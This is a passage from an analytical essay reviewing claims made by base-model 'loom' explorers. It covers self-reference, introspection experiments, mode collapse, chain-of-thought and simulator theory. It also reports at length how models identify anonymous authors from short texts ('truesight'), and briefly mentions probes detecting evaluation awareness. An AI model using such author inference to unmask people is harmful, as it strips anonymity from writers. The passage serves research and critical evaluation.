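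Evans had expected a base model to answer as a person would. GPT-3.5 sometimes did, for instance answering as a programmer called Bob who lived in Chicago. Evans believed that GPT-4-base's training data ended in 2021, when few web pages contained conversations between people and AIs. Nothing in its training had obviously taught it to connect the word "yourself" with a neural network.

Nobody picked the best of the 20 answers, so they are good evidence that GPT-4-base can write about AI without a user steering it there. They are weaker evidence that the model describes itself as an AI. Some answers did so directly, but others had a human narrator who talked a lot about AI, or consisted of code for a language model. Evans calls the answers very incoherent. With only 20 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 51% to 91%.

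The question itself also helped the model, because people rarely ask each other to explain what they are and how they came to be in their current situation. Evans thinks the most likely explanation is that such questions are typical of conversations with AIs. The model would then be continuing a familiar kind of document, without any deeper knowledge of itself. He still finds it remarkable that about 100 words could call up what must have been a very small part of the training data.

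One could test his explanation by asking GPT-4-base the same questions about someone else instead of "you", such as how a lighthouse keeper got into his situation, and counting how often it still brings up AI. If the rate stayed near 75%, the odd phrasing would be the cause. If it fell close to zero, the "you" would matter, though perhaps only as a cue to the kind of document.

### Recognising its own writing

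If a base model works out what it is from its own prose, it should be able to tell that prose from a person's. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They showed a model one text at a time, with the instructions given to the writer, and asked whether the model had written it. They scored the model as correct when it gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's text on the same task, so guessing would score 50%.

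| Texts | Chat version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and answers from Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat version clearly beat chance on three of the four sets, and the base version on none. When the base version was shown two texts side by side and had to pick its own, it sometimes did worse if the lengths differed. It apparently detected the difference but treated greater length as a sign that someone else had written the text, when its own texts were the longer ones.

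Ackerman and Panickssery found an activation pattern in the chat version that was stronger for the model's own texts. The pattern was also stronger for self-written texts in the base version, but there it was unrelated to the answers. So a base model may hold information about authorship that a yes-or-no question doesn't reveal.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured this gap for a related question, whether a human or an AI wrote a text. He used six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions. The AI texts came from other models, so the test did not measure whether a model recognises its own writing. For each German text, Laubrock compared the model's answer with that of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

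His measure of success, d′, is 0 for guessing and negative if the scores rank the texts the wrong way round. The share of human–AI pairs that a score ranks correctly is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Converted this way, his results are:

| Texts | Probes, median of base and post-trained models | Base models' answers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages, cut to 25 words | 83% | 32% to 49% |
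| Newspaper segments | 97% | 40% to 66% |
| Textbook summaries | over 99% | 47% to 88% |

The models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but most of their answers were no better than chance, and some were reliably worse. Post-training lowered d′ by a further 0.34 on average. Placing 16 labelled examples before each text improved many models' answers, so part of the problem was that the models had associated the wrong features with AI writing.

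This gives the inference explanation some support, because the clues it needs are available inside base models. But a classifier that only counted words did about as well as the probes, so the clues are largely vocabulary and style. They also change with the kind of text. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper segments to the chat messages, it tended to rank them the wrong way round. A base model would therefore have to learn the clues for news stories and for chat messages separately, which web-scale training might well teach it. Laubrock tested what the models answered but did not test whether they would continue a machine's text differently from a person's.

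G. and Lindsey measured next-token uncertainty without asking the models any questions, and found that base models were about as uncertain on their own text as on other models' text. Among post-trained models, the difference between the two was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion, so a negative result from a small model is weak evidence about a large one. But the Llama base model in their main comparison had 70 billion parameters, so its result is unlikely to be due to small size. In Olmo 3, whose makers published a checkpoint after each training stage, the first stage of post-training produced the difference only in text marked as the assistant's. The difference spread to unmarked text, the kind an explorer uses, after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers.

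Base models can also represent something about their circumstances without recognising their own writing. Laubrock cites research on one model's published checkpoints which found that the base model already represented whether a prompt was part of an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) followed Olmo 3 through its training stages and found that probes could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied. These probes may detect only that test prompts look like tests, which an outsider reading the prompts could also notice.

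### Detecting a planted thought

The experiments with inserted concepts set a much higher standard. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* used 50 words, such as "bread" and "lightning". For each word, the experimenters recorded the model's activations when a prompt asked about it and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The result was a pattern for the concept, which they could add to the model's activations while it answered a question. They told the model that this would happen on half the trials and asked whether it detected an injected thought. To pass, the model had to report the injected thought before mentioning the word, and then name the concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred from its own output that something was wrong.

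Claude Opus 4.1, a post-trained model, passed about 20% of the time at the best setting, and none of the publicly released chat models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The base models had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none of them scored above zero after false alarms were subtracted from correct identifications.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, claimed to detect an injected thought in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection, except at the highest strength, and in 42.3% of trials without one. Its answers therefore did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. A base version of Olmo 3.1 showed a similar pattern. The post-trained Gemma claimed a detection in 10.8% of injection trials at one setting and in none of the trials without an injection.

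A base model completing this transcript predicts what a character in such a conversation would answer, and both "yes" and "no" are reasonable predictions. The paper traced the change in Olmo 3.1 to DPO. After the earlier training on example answers, the model's false alarms still exceeded its correct detections by 11.5 percentage points. After DPO, correct detections were ahead by 9.8 points. Applying DPO directly to the base model also put correct detections ahead, by 8.4 points.

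The wording of the prompt mattered even for the post-trained Gemma. When the question appeared in a story about an AI, or in a dialogue between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, the model began to report injections that hadn't happened. This is a reason for caution about loom sessions, where fictional characters often make such claims.

Researchers still disagree about what the successful models are doing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that these models can detect injections but asks whether they represent their own states or just react to an irregularity and then report it. The paper also cites a critique by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models can tell something is unusual but often guess the wrong concept.

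These results are evidence against level 4 in the base models tested. They provide little evidence about levels 1 and 2, which don't require a model to inspect its own activations.

### Models that have never seen a chatbot

It is hard to rule out that any modern base model is copying from text about language models, but several groups have now trained models only on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). *Lüshi-1840* (2026) introduces a Classical Chinese model trained on text up to 1840, and cites talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1930.

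Nobody seems to have sampled these models for self-reference. The published sample from GPT-1914 continues a passage on photography and soon goes wrong, advising that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least". It then carries on about gelatine plates, with no suggestion that something odd is writing the text. One short sample chosen to illustrate period style can't show how often these models refer to themselves, but it does show that a flawed passage can lead to more of the same subject.

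An unselected run of a few thousand samples would take little compute. A low rate wouldn't show whether modern models get the idea from chat logs or from science fiction, though, because a 1913 cutoff removes nearly all fiction about computers and simulated worlds as well as discussions of GPT-2. A model trained only on text from before the cutoff could still write that an automaton, a spirit or a dreamer might be writing the page, which would be self-reference at level 1. The test would also depend on thorough filtering, since a modern preface in a scanned book could reintroduce the missing ideas. Luo and colleagues filtered their corpus extensively by date, partly for this reason.

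### Short prompts and long texts

GPT-4-base could associate a question about "yourself" with AI without knowing that it was GPT-4. Yet some researchers in 2026 assume that base models have no situational awareness. One argument is that a base Llama can't know it is Llama, because its makers only teach it that during post-training. This is convincing about the model's name, but not about what kind of thing the model is.

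Explorers reply that short test prompts miss behavior that long, coherent texts bring out. Janus reports that self-reference in GPT-4-base developed as a text went on, and came sooner when the text was coherent. The experiments so far hardly test this. Ackerman and Panickssery used short summaries and continuations, Laubrock's chat messages stopped after 25 words, and the model had to answer immediately in the injection experiments. If evidence about authorship accumulates slowly, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a model might need hundreds of tokens before that evidence made any difference.

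The reply has two problems. Users make more choices in longer loom texts, so length and selection increase together. And unless explorers say in advance how long a text must be, they can answer any negative result by asking for a longer one. Comparing selected and unselected texts of a fixed length would solve both problems.

### A test that could settle it

The prompts should come from people, who would write them without a model's help and without mentioning AI, simulations or looms. Unpublished documents would work well, because a model can't have memorised how they continue. The set should include dull documents such as recipes and tax guides, realistic stories and surreal ones. The experimenters should publish the prompts and the counting rule before they generate anything. They would then compare four groups of texts:

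| Group | Who chooses the continuation | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Human documents | The human author | How often people write such passages |
| Plain samples | Nobody | How often the model writes them unaided |
| Random-choice loom | A program picks one of four at random | Whether the interface itself changes the rate |
| Human loom | A user keeps the most interesting of four | How much selection adds |

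Each generated text could consist of 50 continuations of 100 tokens each, sampled at temperature 1. Picking continuations at random doesn't change the texts on average, so if the plain samples and the random-choice loom differ, something in the interface is affecting the text. For example, a loom that hides empty continuations would hide the cases in which GPT-4-base supposedly scolded its user and ended the document. If human users are allowed to cut continuations short, the random-choice program should cut at the same positions.

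Raters would judge the texts without knowing which group they came from and record the highest of the first three levels that each text reaches. Two raters should judge every text independently, so that readers can see how often they disagree. One person would need around 190 hours to read 770 texts of about 3,750 words each. A program could flag likely passages, as long as the raters also check a random sample of the texts it didn't flag.

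The number of samples depends on the rate that the experimenters want to detect. If 300 independent samples contain no self-referring text, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Telling two rates p₁ and p₂ apart takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

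With rates of 1% and 3%, this comes to about 770 samples per group. The formula assumes independent samples, but continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If each prompt supplies 26 samples and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 25 × 0.05, or 2.25, to about 1,730. Adding prompts would help more than drawing more samples from the same ones.

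The sample size needed also depends on the unit being counted. In the earlier example of a 50-step session, 39% of unselected texts contained a self-referring passage, compared with 87% when a user followed every one that appeared. By the formula, telling these rates apart takes only about a dozen texts per group, so even 30 human loom sessions would be informative if selection has an effect that large. Detecting a small effect would take hundreds of sessions, and the user would have to read about 15,000 words of continuations in each.

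The models should include a large open-weight one, such as the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and two sizes of Olmo 3, chosen because its training data is public. The same test could be run on TypewriterLM with prompts in the style of its period. The few people with access to GPT-4-base could run the published prompts and release their counts, even if they couldn't share the model.

If plain samples refer to themselves no more often than the human documents do, but texts that people made with a loom do so far more often, selection explains most of the reports. If plain samples exceed the human rate mainly after surreal prompts, genre is the more likely source. The strongest support for the explorers' claim would be a high rate of self-reference in plain samples that began as recipes and tax guides, especially if the rate rose as the texts got longer.

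## Which other observations from loom sessions held up?

Counting how often base models write about themselves takes a lot of reading and some judgement about what to count. Explorers also made claims that were easier for other people to check. They reported that a base model can often tell who wrote an unsigned text, that post-training makes a model's answers more alike, and that GPT-3 solved more problems when it worked through them step by step. They also thought that GPT-4-base reacted strongly to small flaws in a prompt, but nobody seems to have measured this.

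### Reading a name from the probabilities

The early stories about truesight involve GPT-4-base. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, wanted the model's help with a piece of writing and simulated a conversation about it. The other character in the conversation kept insisting that Drexler had written the piece. A Haskell programmer gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it generated a link to the repository for her drafts, with her name in the link. Janus vouches for both stories in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*. Drexler told Janus the first, and someone Janus was mentoring saw the second, but Janus didn't know whether anyone still had the records.

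Janus then ran a test on two comments under the same forum post, one by Gwern and one by Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI evaluation organisation METR. Janus pasted each comment into a template ending in "- comment by" and looked up the probabilities that GPT-4-base gave to the next token. This method produces no samples for the user to select from. A name can span several tokens, but the first was enough here because "gw" almost always led to "gwern" and "G" to "Gwern". For Gwern's comment, those two tokens had a combined probability of about 92%. For Barnes's comment, her name got about 6% and wasn't the model's first guess.

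Even 6% is a lot for one name among everyone who writes online. To see how much the comment contributed, Janus compared each name's probability after that person's own comment with its probability after the other person's comment. For Gwern, the comparisons use only the "gw" token. Janus also ran the prompts on davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff.

| | Gwern | Barnes |
|---|---|---|
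| Probability from GPT-4-base after the person's own comment | about 92% | about 6% |
| How many times likelier than after the other person's comment | 35 | 1,098 |
| The same ratio for davinci-002 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Gain from davinci-002 to GPT-4-base on the person's own comment | 66 times (4.2 nats) | 576 times (6.4 nats) |

Judging by the second row, Barnes's comment was more revealing. GPT-4-base assigned Gwern a probability of up to 2.6% even when given Barnes's comment, because he is a likely author of almost any comment about language models. The probability of Barnes's name rose a thousandfold from about 0.005%. The weaker model's probabilities also moved in the right direction, but they were too small for anyone to notice in ordinary use.

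A loom session can make truesight look stronger than it is. Janus expected someone like Barnes to see her own name after "a dozen or so" attempts. At 6% per attempt, the chance of at least one hit in 12 is 52%. A loom that shows four continuations at a time makes 12 attempts in three steps, and a user who sees their own name that quickly will probably remember it better than the continuations without it.

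### Easy cases

Gwern later got the same result from GPT-4-base by pasting in one of his new comments, followed by a date and the word "Author". Another forum user asked the public, post-trained GPT-4 about Gwern's comment ten times and got his name every time, so the ability wasn't limited to base models. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct named him in nine tries out of ten.

Replying to Janus, Jacob Pfau agreed with the general point but called Gwern a particularly easy case, because Gwern has more than 11,000 comments on the forum LessWrong. Pfau had given GPT-3 a harder test, using newly collected tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers. The right account was among the model's top three guesses at least 10% of the time. After roughly correcting for tweets that mentioned their author's own name or organisation, he put the accuracy at about 10%. He was working from memory, but even 10%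 is far above chance.

Truesight also covers inferring facts about an author other than their name. One GPT-4-base user wrote a personal blog post and had the model continue the blog. The model wrote a second post, titled "ideas i endorse", which included several rare beliefs that the user held but didn't think the first post had revealed. It also included beliefs the user didn't hold, and missed the user's main interests at the time, AI and the long-term future. Results like this are hard to assess because nobody knows how many of the beliefs would have fit a different author of a similar post.

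Demographic facts are easier to score. In a 2024 project for the MATS training programme, researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles written in 2012 and asked it for one fact about the author at a time. They compared its answers with a baseline based only on how common each group was.

| Fact about the author | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
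| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Education | 56% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Age (30 and under, or over 30) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

When the researchers removed profiles with words that gave away the author's gender, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. The model was still right about gender 80% of the time on student essays too recent to be in its training data. For sexuality, it did much worse than someone who answered "straight" every time. Its probabilities for age were also slightly worse than the baseline's, even though it picked the right age group more often. So the model could infer some hidden facts about authors well, but someone who saw only its successes would have overestimated how many.

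### The journalist and her friends

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words of an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television comedy. She reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay written 15 years earlier. To rule out leaks from her account, she used a private chat, repeated the test through the API and had a friend run it on his own computer.

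Other writers tested whether models could identify them from their writing. *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reports that Claude reliably identified its author, who claims to be among the most minor internet personalities, while saying it didn't know who he was. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all named him from three short unpublished passages. None of them recognised his college application drafts from 2003.

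*‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a reading list on Gwern's website, links to several more reports from 2026. The list can't be used to estimate how often Claude succeeds, because people it fails to recognise have little reason to write about it. Piper did look for failures, and found that Claude couldn't name her friends who publish little under their own names. For one of them, though, it guessed two other people from the same private chat channel, one of whom was Piper.

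*Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* gives a less alarming explanation of that near miss. Piper is the best-known writer in her niche and typical of its style, so her name is a natural guess for anyone who writes like her circle. One of Piper's readers suspected that the model had learned to associate her with author-guessing games, because she often tests models this way. Either would make her name more likely before the model had read any of the text, much as Gwern's name was likely after any comment about language models. Answering these objections requires a large set of texts by people who aren't famous.

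### Fifteen thousand private reviews

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so a model couldn't have memorised who wrote which. A team member who had been a programme chair of the conference ran this part alone to keep the reviews private. Given one review, each model had to name the author without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples.

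Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.4% of the reviews. Opus 5.5 did so for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. These figures count names with small variations, such as a missing middle name, as correct. Requiring an exact match lowers Fable's score to 50.1%.

Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of Reddit comments posted after its training data ended. The rate was 2% for accounts that had been inactive in the forum over the previous year and 69% for those with more than 500 posts there. Desai and colleagues also gave each model only a person's name and asked how well it knew that person. Fable identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated as completely unknown and 76% of those by people it rated as very familiar. The critics were therefore right that a writer has to be known to the model, but the writer doesn't have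 to be famous, since many of the reviewers were ordinary researchers.

A model may identify an author partly from the topic rather than the voice, because reviews and papers contain many clues about who would care about their subject. When Opus 5.5 received only five keywords about each of 34 recent papers and had to name two researchers who work on the problem, it named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When it received the full text and had to name who wrote it, it was right for 76%. Janus had made a similar point about Gwern's comment, saying that only a few people had publicly written about language models in such detail.

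Style still contributes a good deal. In a smaller set of private reviews, Argon rewrote each text to hide the author's style while keeping the content. This cut the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon from about 41% to about 15%.

The models' explanations help less in separating the two. Piper found that Claude's reasons for naming her were often nonsense, such as that effective altruists supposedly love her favourite film. Desai and colleagues had a program check 5,414 factual claims from explanations of the ICML guesses, and it found support for 95.9% of them. But a model can give a true reason that had nothing to do with its guess.

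*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes AI agents that search the web and query databases to work out who is behind an account. This threatens anonymity in a different way from truesight.

The main claim about truesight has held up better than most of what explorers reported. Janus also predicted that the ability would improve sharply with newer models, and Fable scored 31% on Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier. It is still unclear whether base models are better at truesight than assistants, as the explorers believed, because the 2026 tests included only post-trained models.

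### The same answer every time

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by Janus published on 8 November 2022, compared davinci with text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. When asked for a random number, text-davinci-002 kept giving 97, much as InstructGPT kept giving 63 in the example on Astral Codex Ten.

The post also described another model, which OpenAI had trained to write text with a positive mood. Its stories ended in wedding parties, however they began. One commenter thought that the program scoring the mood rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events, so a wedding was always the safest ending. In text-davinci-002, by contrast, the answer the model kept giving depended on the prompt.

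Entropy, the probability-weighted average of −log₂ p over the possible answers, measures this loss of variety. If a base model picks each number from 1 to 10 equally often, the entropy of its answers is 3.32 bits. If post-training gives 7 a probability of 99.9% and splits the rest evenly, the entropy falls to 0.015 bits. Raising the temperature to 2 would hardly help, because 7 would still come up 91% of the time. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* says that with real models, too, raising the temperature no longer produces different answers to choose from. This matters in a loom because a user shown four nearly identical branches has no real choice.

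Some of this narrowing is deliberate. One commenter on Janus's post argued that if a model assigns a statement an 80% chance of being true, an assistant should always answer "probably", rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" the rest of the time. The commenter suggested that OpenAI offer both kinds of model. The complaint about narrowing is stronger for requests that call for variety, such as random numbers or stories. Gwern also cites models that turn unrhymed poems into rhymed ones, or that can't imitate the range of opinions in a population.

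### The wrong cause

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a program first learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Janus had assumed that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 this way.

The model hadn't been trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback. OpenAI later described this method as further training on example answers written by people and on model outputs rated 7 out of 7. Janus changed the title of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, added a correction at the top and left the rest as it was, telling readers to substitute "mystery method" for "RLHF". Janus also wrote in the correction that they couldn't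 remember how everyone had come to accept the assumption without question.

The observations didn't depend on the assumption, since anyone with API access could give both models the same prompt and compare the answers. The cause was harder to establish. Janus asked Jan Leike of OpenAI which models had produced the top-rated outputs, and Leike answered that most were previously trained models and few or none were base models. Janus pointed out that if an RLHF model that tended to give the same answers had produced those outputs, RLHF could still be part of the cause.

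*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tested the original explanation. It defined mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its outputs, and found more of it in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models. Some RLHF models even had higher entropy than base models. But to a commenter on the post who had worked with samples, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, seemed much more collapsed than text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-002 much more collapsed than davinci. Both could be right, because a model can tell the same story every time in different words, and entropy measured token by token would miss that.

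A little algebra shows why either method can reduce variety. Let p(y) be the base model's probability for an answer y, and a(y) the chance that raters give that answer top marks. A model that learns perfectly from top-rated samples of the base model ends up with

q(y) ∝ p(y) · a(y)

This is the same filtering that a loom user does when generating continuations until one is good enough. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If r(y) is the predicted rating and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible result for the training program is

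q(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Both methods multiply the original probability by a factor that favours well-rated answers. A strong penalty keeps RLHF close to the base model and preserves more variety, while a weak one lets the best-rated answers dominate. Repeated filtering can also have a large effect. In an invented example, 2% of a base model's random numbers are 97, and raters are twice as likely to approve 97 as any other number. After one round of filtering and retraining, 97's share is about 4%. If each new model supplies the samples for the next round, the share reaches 40% after five rounds and 95% after ten. Raters' mild preference could therefore become a model's fixed answer, so it matters whether the samples came from base models.

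Later academic work supports the observation. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found lower entropy and less varied outputs in the chat versions. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the loss of variety to raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. It proposes asking the model for several answers with their probabilities instead of one. Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists both papers, along with dozens of other works on the subject.

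More recent studies cited by Desai and colleagues find that AI stories and arguments have become alike, even across companies. This similarity is related to mode collapse, but the studies didn't compare models before and after post-training, so they don't isolate its effect. The companies' models can still be told apart, as Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

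Janus later thought that the post's biggest contribution was to popularise a phrase for the problem, and that the details of the case study mattered less. The phrase did spread, but the details let other people discover that the first explanation was wrong.

### Working in steps

In the summer of 2020, AI Dungeon players noticed that characters did better at arithmetic when asked to explain each step. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little work on a long problem if it answers immediately. If the text states intermediate results first, the model can use them when it predicts the rest. For example, if the text already gives 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, the model only has to add 340 and 68 to find 17 × 24.

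The players posted individual conversations without success rates, so a correct answer in a transcript might have been the fifth attempt. They were also using Dragon, a fine-tuned model. Reynolds and McDonell recommended the technique for plain GPT-3 in another February 2021 paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which suggested starting an answer with a sentence about splitting the problem into steps.

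The best-known controlled test came in January 2022, about a year and a half after the players' reports. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues at Google gave models eight solved examples before each mathematical word problem. The largest version of PaLM, a base model with no post-training, solved 18% of a set of school-level problems when the examples showed only answers and 57% when they also showed the reasoning. This confirmed the effect without anyone choosing among the model's answers.

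The players reported the trick first, but they had found it useful in only one game. Later experiments established how much it helped and that small models gained little or nothing from it. Looms didn't exist yet when the players found the trick, but like loom users, they spent many hours with a model and tried things that no benchmark tested.

### Small flaws in a prompt

Explorers had the impression that GPT-4-base was unusually sensitive to prompt quality, partly because Janus reported that it produced rebukes after incoherent passages. Gwern had a similar experience when he tried to discuss an unpublished essay with the model. The conversation became manipulative, and the model eventually generated text accusing him of smelling like GPT-2. He wondered whether he had caused this by talking to a base model the way people talk to assistants, with brusque orders and corrections that would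 annoy a human.

No one seems to have published a measurement of this impression, and it isn't clear exactly what it predicts. Janus also reported that a few out-of-place details didn't change GPT-4-base's interpretation of a prompt once it had settled on one. A model could keep its interpretation and still write worse prose, or write good prose in which a character complains about the flaw, and each possibility would need its own test.

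A control that Desai and colleagues ran for a different question suggests a design. To see whether models relied on dates when judging if a person or an AI had written a text, they changed every year in 190 documents to 2026 and asked again. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on either who wrote the prose or who supplied the ideas, no more than when given the same prompt twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on who supplied the ideas. The repeated run was needed to tell a reaction to the dates from ordinary randomness.

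To test whether GPT-4-base reacts more strongly than other models to flaws in a prompt, an experimenter could take human-written prompts, add one typo, contradiction or blunt order to a copy of each, and generate one continuation from each version. Readers would then pick the better continuation in each pair without knowing which prompt it came from. If the flaw made no difference, they would choose the continuation of the clean prompt about half the time. If they actually preferred it 60% of the time, about 195 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The experimenter would also have to run the same prompts through davinci-002 or an open-weight base model for comparison.

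### What made a claim easy to check

The claims that survived testing could all be measured without relying on a reader's taste. A comment has one author, a multiplication has one right answer, and a program can calculate the entropy of a list of random numbers. Anyone can find out how often the model is wrong by running the prompt a hundred times or reading the probabilities directly.

Other people could also test the claims on models they had access to. Davinci and text-davinci-002 were both on OpenAI's API in 2022, so readers could check the collapse while the argument about its cause continued. Few people could run Janus's authorship test on GPT-4-base, but a similar question worked on the public GPT-4, and by 2026 anyone with a chat window could try it. People can't use other models in this way to check a claim about behavior unique to GPT-4-base.

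Even the claims that held up needed testing that loom sessions don't do well. Researchers needed thousands of reviews to show whose writing a model can recognise, and a comparison of training methods to show that mode collapse can occur without RLHF. Explorers were often right that a phenomenon existed before they knew how common it was or what caused it.

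## What did the practice add to theories of language models?

Explorers also produced a theory of what a base model is. Janus set it out in *Simulators*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Janus argued that a system trained only to predict text would, if it kept getting better at that, become a simulator, distinct from any of the characters in the text it produces. Many later accounts of AI assistants rely on the same distinction.

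### Why the older categories didn't fit

Alignment theorists began work before any AI system was capable enough to study, so they reasoned about hypothetical ones. They sorted these systems by what their makers would optimise them to do.

| Type | What its makers optimise it for | How a base model differs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reaching a goal by open-ended action | It continues the speeches of two enemies equally well |
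| Oracle | Giving true answers | Training rewards the likely answer, even if it is false |
| Genie | Carrying out commands | It may continue a command with more commands |
| Tool | Doing one specific task | It has no specific task beyond predicting text |

A base model can behave like any of these for a while. In one of the essay's examples, the prompt describes a desperate smuggler with a bucket of radioactive material, and GPT-3 works out whom he should bribe and how he can get a visa. But the smuggler disappears when the scene changes, and the same model would plan just as readily for the border guards.

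Janus gives several reasons why training on human text shouldn't produce a single goal. The people in the text have conflicting goals and pursue them badly. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, aren't part of anyone's plan. When the next token is uncertain, the model does best by spreading its probability across the possible tokens, whereas an agent that maximises something would choose the best action.

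Janus argues against treating the model as an agent whose only goal is to predict text or play roles. Gwern had said that people who use GPT for long enough start to think of it this way. According to Janus, such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off. But ordinary pretraining gives a model no reason to do any of this, because it generates nothing then and so can't influence what it has to predict next.

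Generative adversarial networks show what such an influence looks like. In these networks, a generator makes pictures and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Janus mentions one that drew anime characters and always posed them with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and hiding them left the discriminator no badly drawn hands to detect. The generator could avoid difficult cases because it determined which generated pictures the discriminator saw. A base model in pretraining has to predict the next token of a real document, however difficult that token is to predict.

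### How a predictor becomes a simulator

The sentence "The answer is a question" supplies several training examples. The model has to predict "answer" after "The", then "is" after "The answer", and so on. Each correct answer becomes part of the next question, which is why the usual sampling loop can run for as long as the user likes:

x_{t+1} ~ p( · | s_t),  s_{t+1} = s_t followed by x_{t+1}

Here s_t is the text after t steps, x_{t+1} is the next token, and p is the model, which stays the same while the text changes at every step. Janus compares the model to a law of physics and the text to the state of a world that develops under that law.

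Conway's Game of Life is a simpler case. A fixed rule determines which squares of a grid are filled at the next step. Some starting patterns produce a "glider", a small shape that travels across the grid, though the rule contains no description of gliders. In Janus's terms, the rule is the simulator and the glider is a simulacrum. In the lighthouse story, the model is the simulator, and the keeper, the storm and the ghost are simulacra. Several simulacra can exist at once, and only some of them have goals.

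The comparison with physics is loose in one important way, because a text specifies only part of the world it describes. The Game of Life has a complete grid at every step, but two pages about a lighthouse keeper leave nearly everything about him undecided. The model supplies his childhood only when the story needs one, and it may supply a different one in another branch.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a wrong answer. Janus argues that a failed prompt shows what one simulacrum can do, and that a different prompt may do better, just as one pupil can fail an exam that another passes under the same laws of physics. The essay reports a 400% gain from the Python-style sorting prompt and cites gains of up to 30% on benchmarks from reordering the examples. These results support trying different prompts, though they don't require the analogy with physics.

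Users cannot always find a better prompt. In *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, a former housemate of Janus recalls that it was fairly difficult to get GPT-4-base to keep playing a truly helpful assistant, and that an attempt to predict stock prices with it failed. The prompt might have caused the first problem, but it probably didn't cause the second.

### Predicting a character without sharing its goals

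Janus's most precise claim is the "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model trained to predict can simulate agents pursuing any goal with any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own abilities. It extends an older thesis in alignment theory, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, by assuming that such agents can be predicted.

A chess example shows why a good predictor doesn't have to produce good play. Suppose that in some position beginners choose the strong move 30% of the time, a dull move 50% and a blunder 20%. The model's average penalty is

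L = −Σ_i q_i ln p_i

where q_i is how often beginners choose move i and p_i is the model's prediction. The penalty is lowest when p equals q, and here it is 1.03 nats. A model that gave the strong move 90% and the others 5% each would play much better chess, but its penalty would be 2.13 nats. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the beginners' blunders, even if it could find the strong move.

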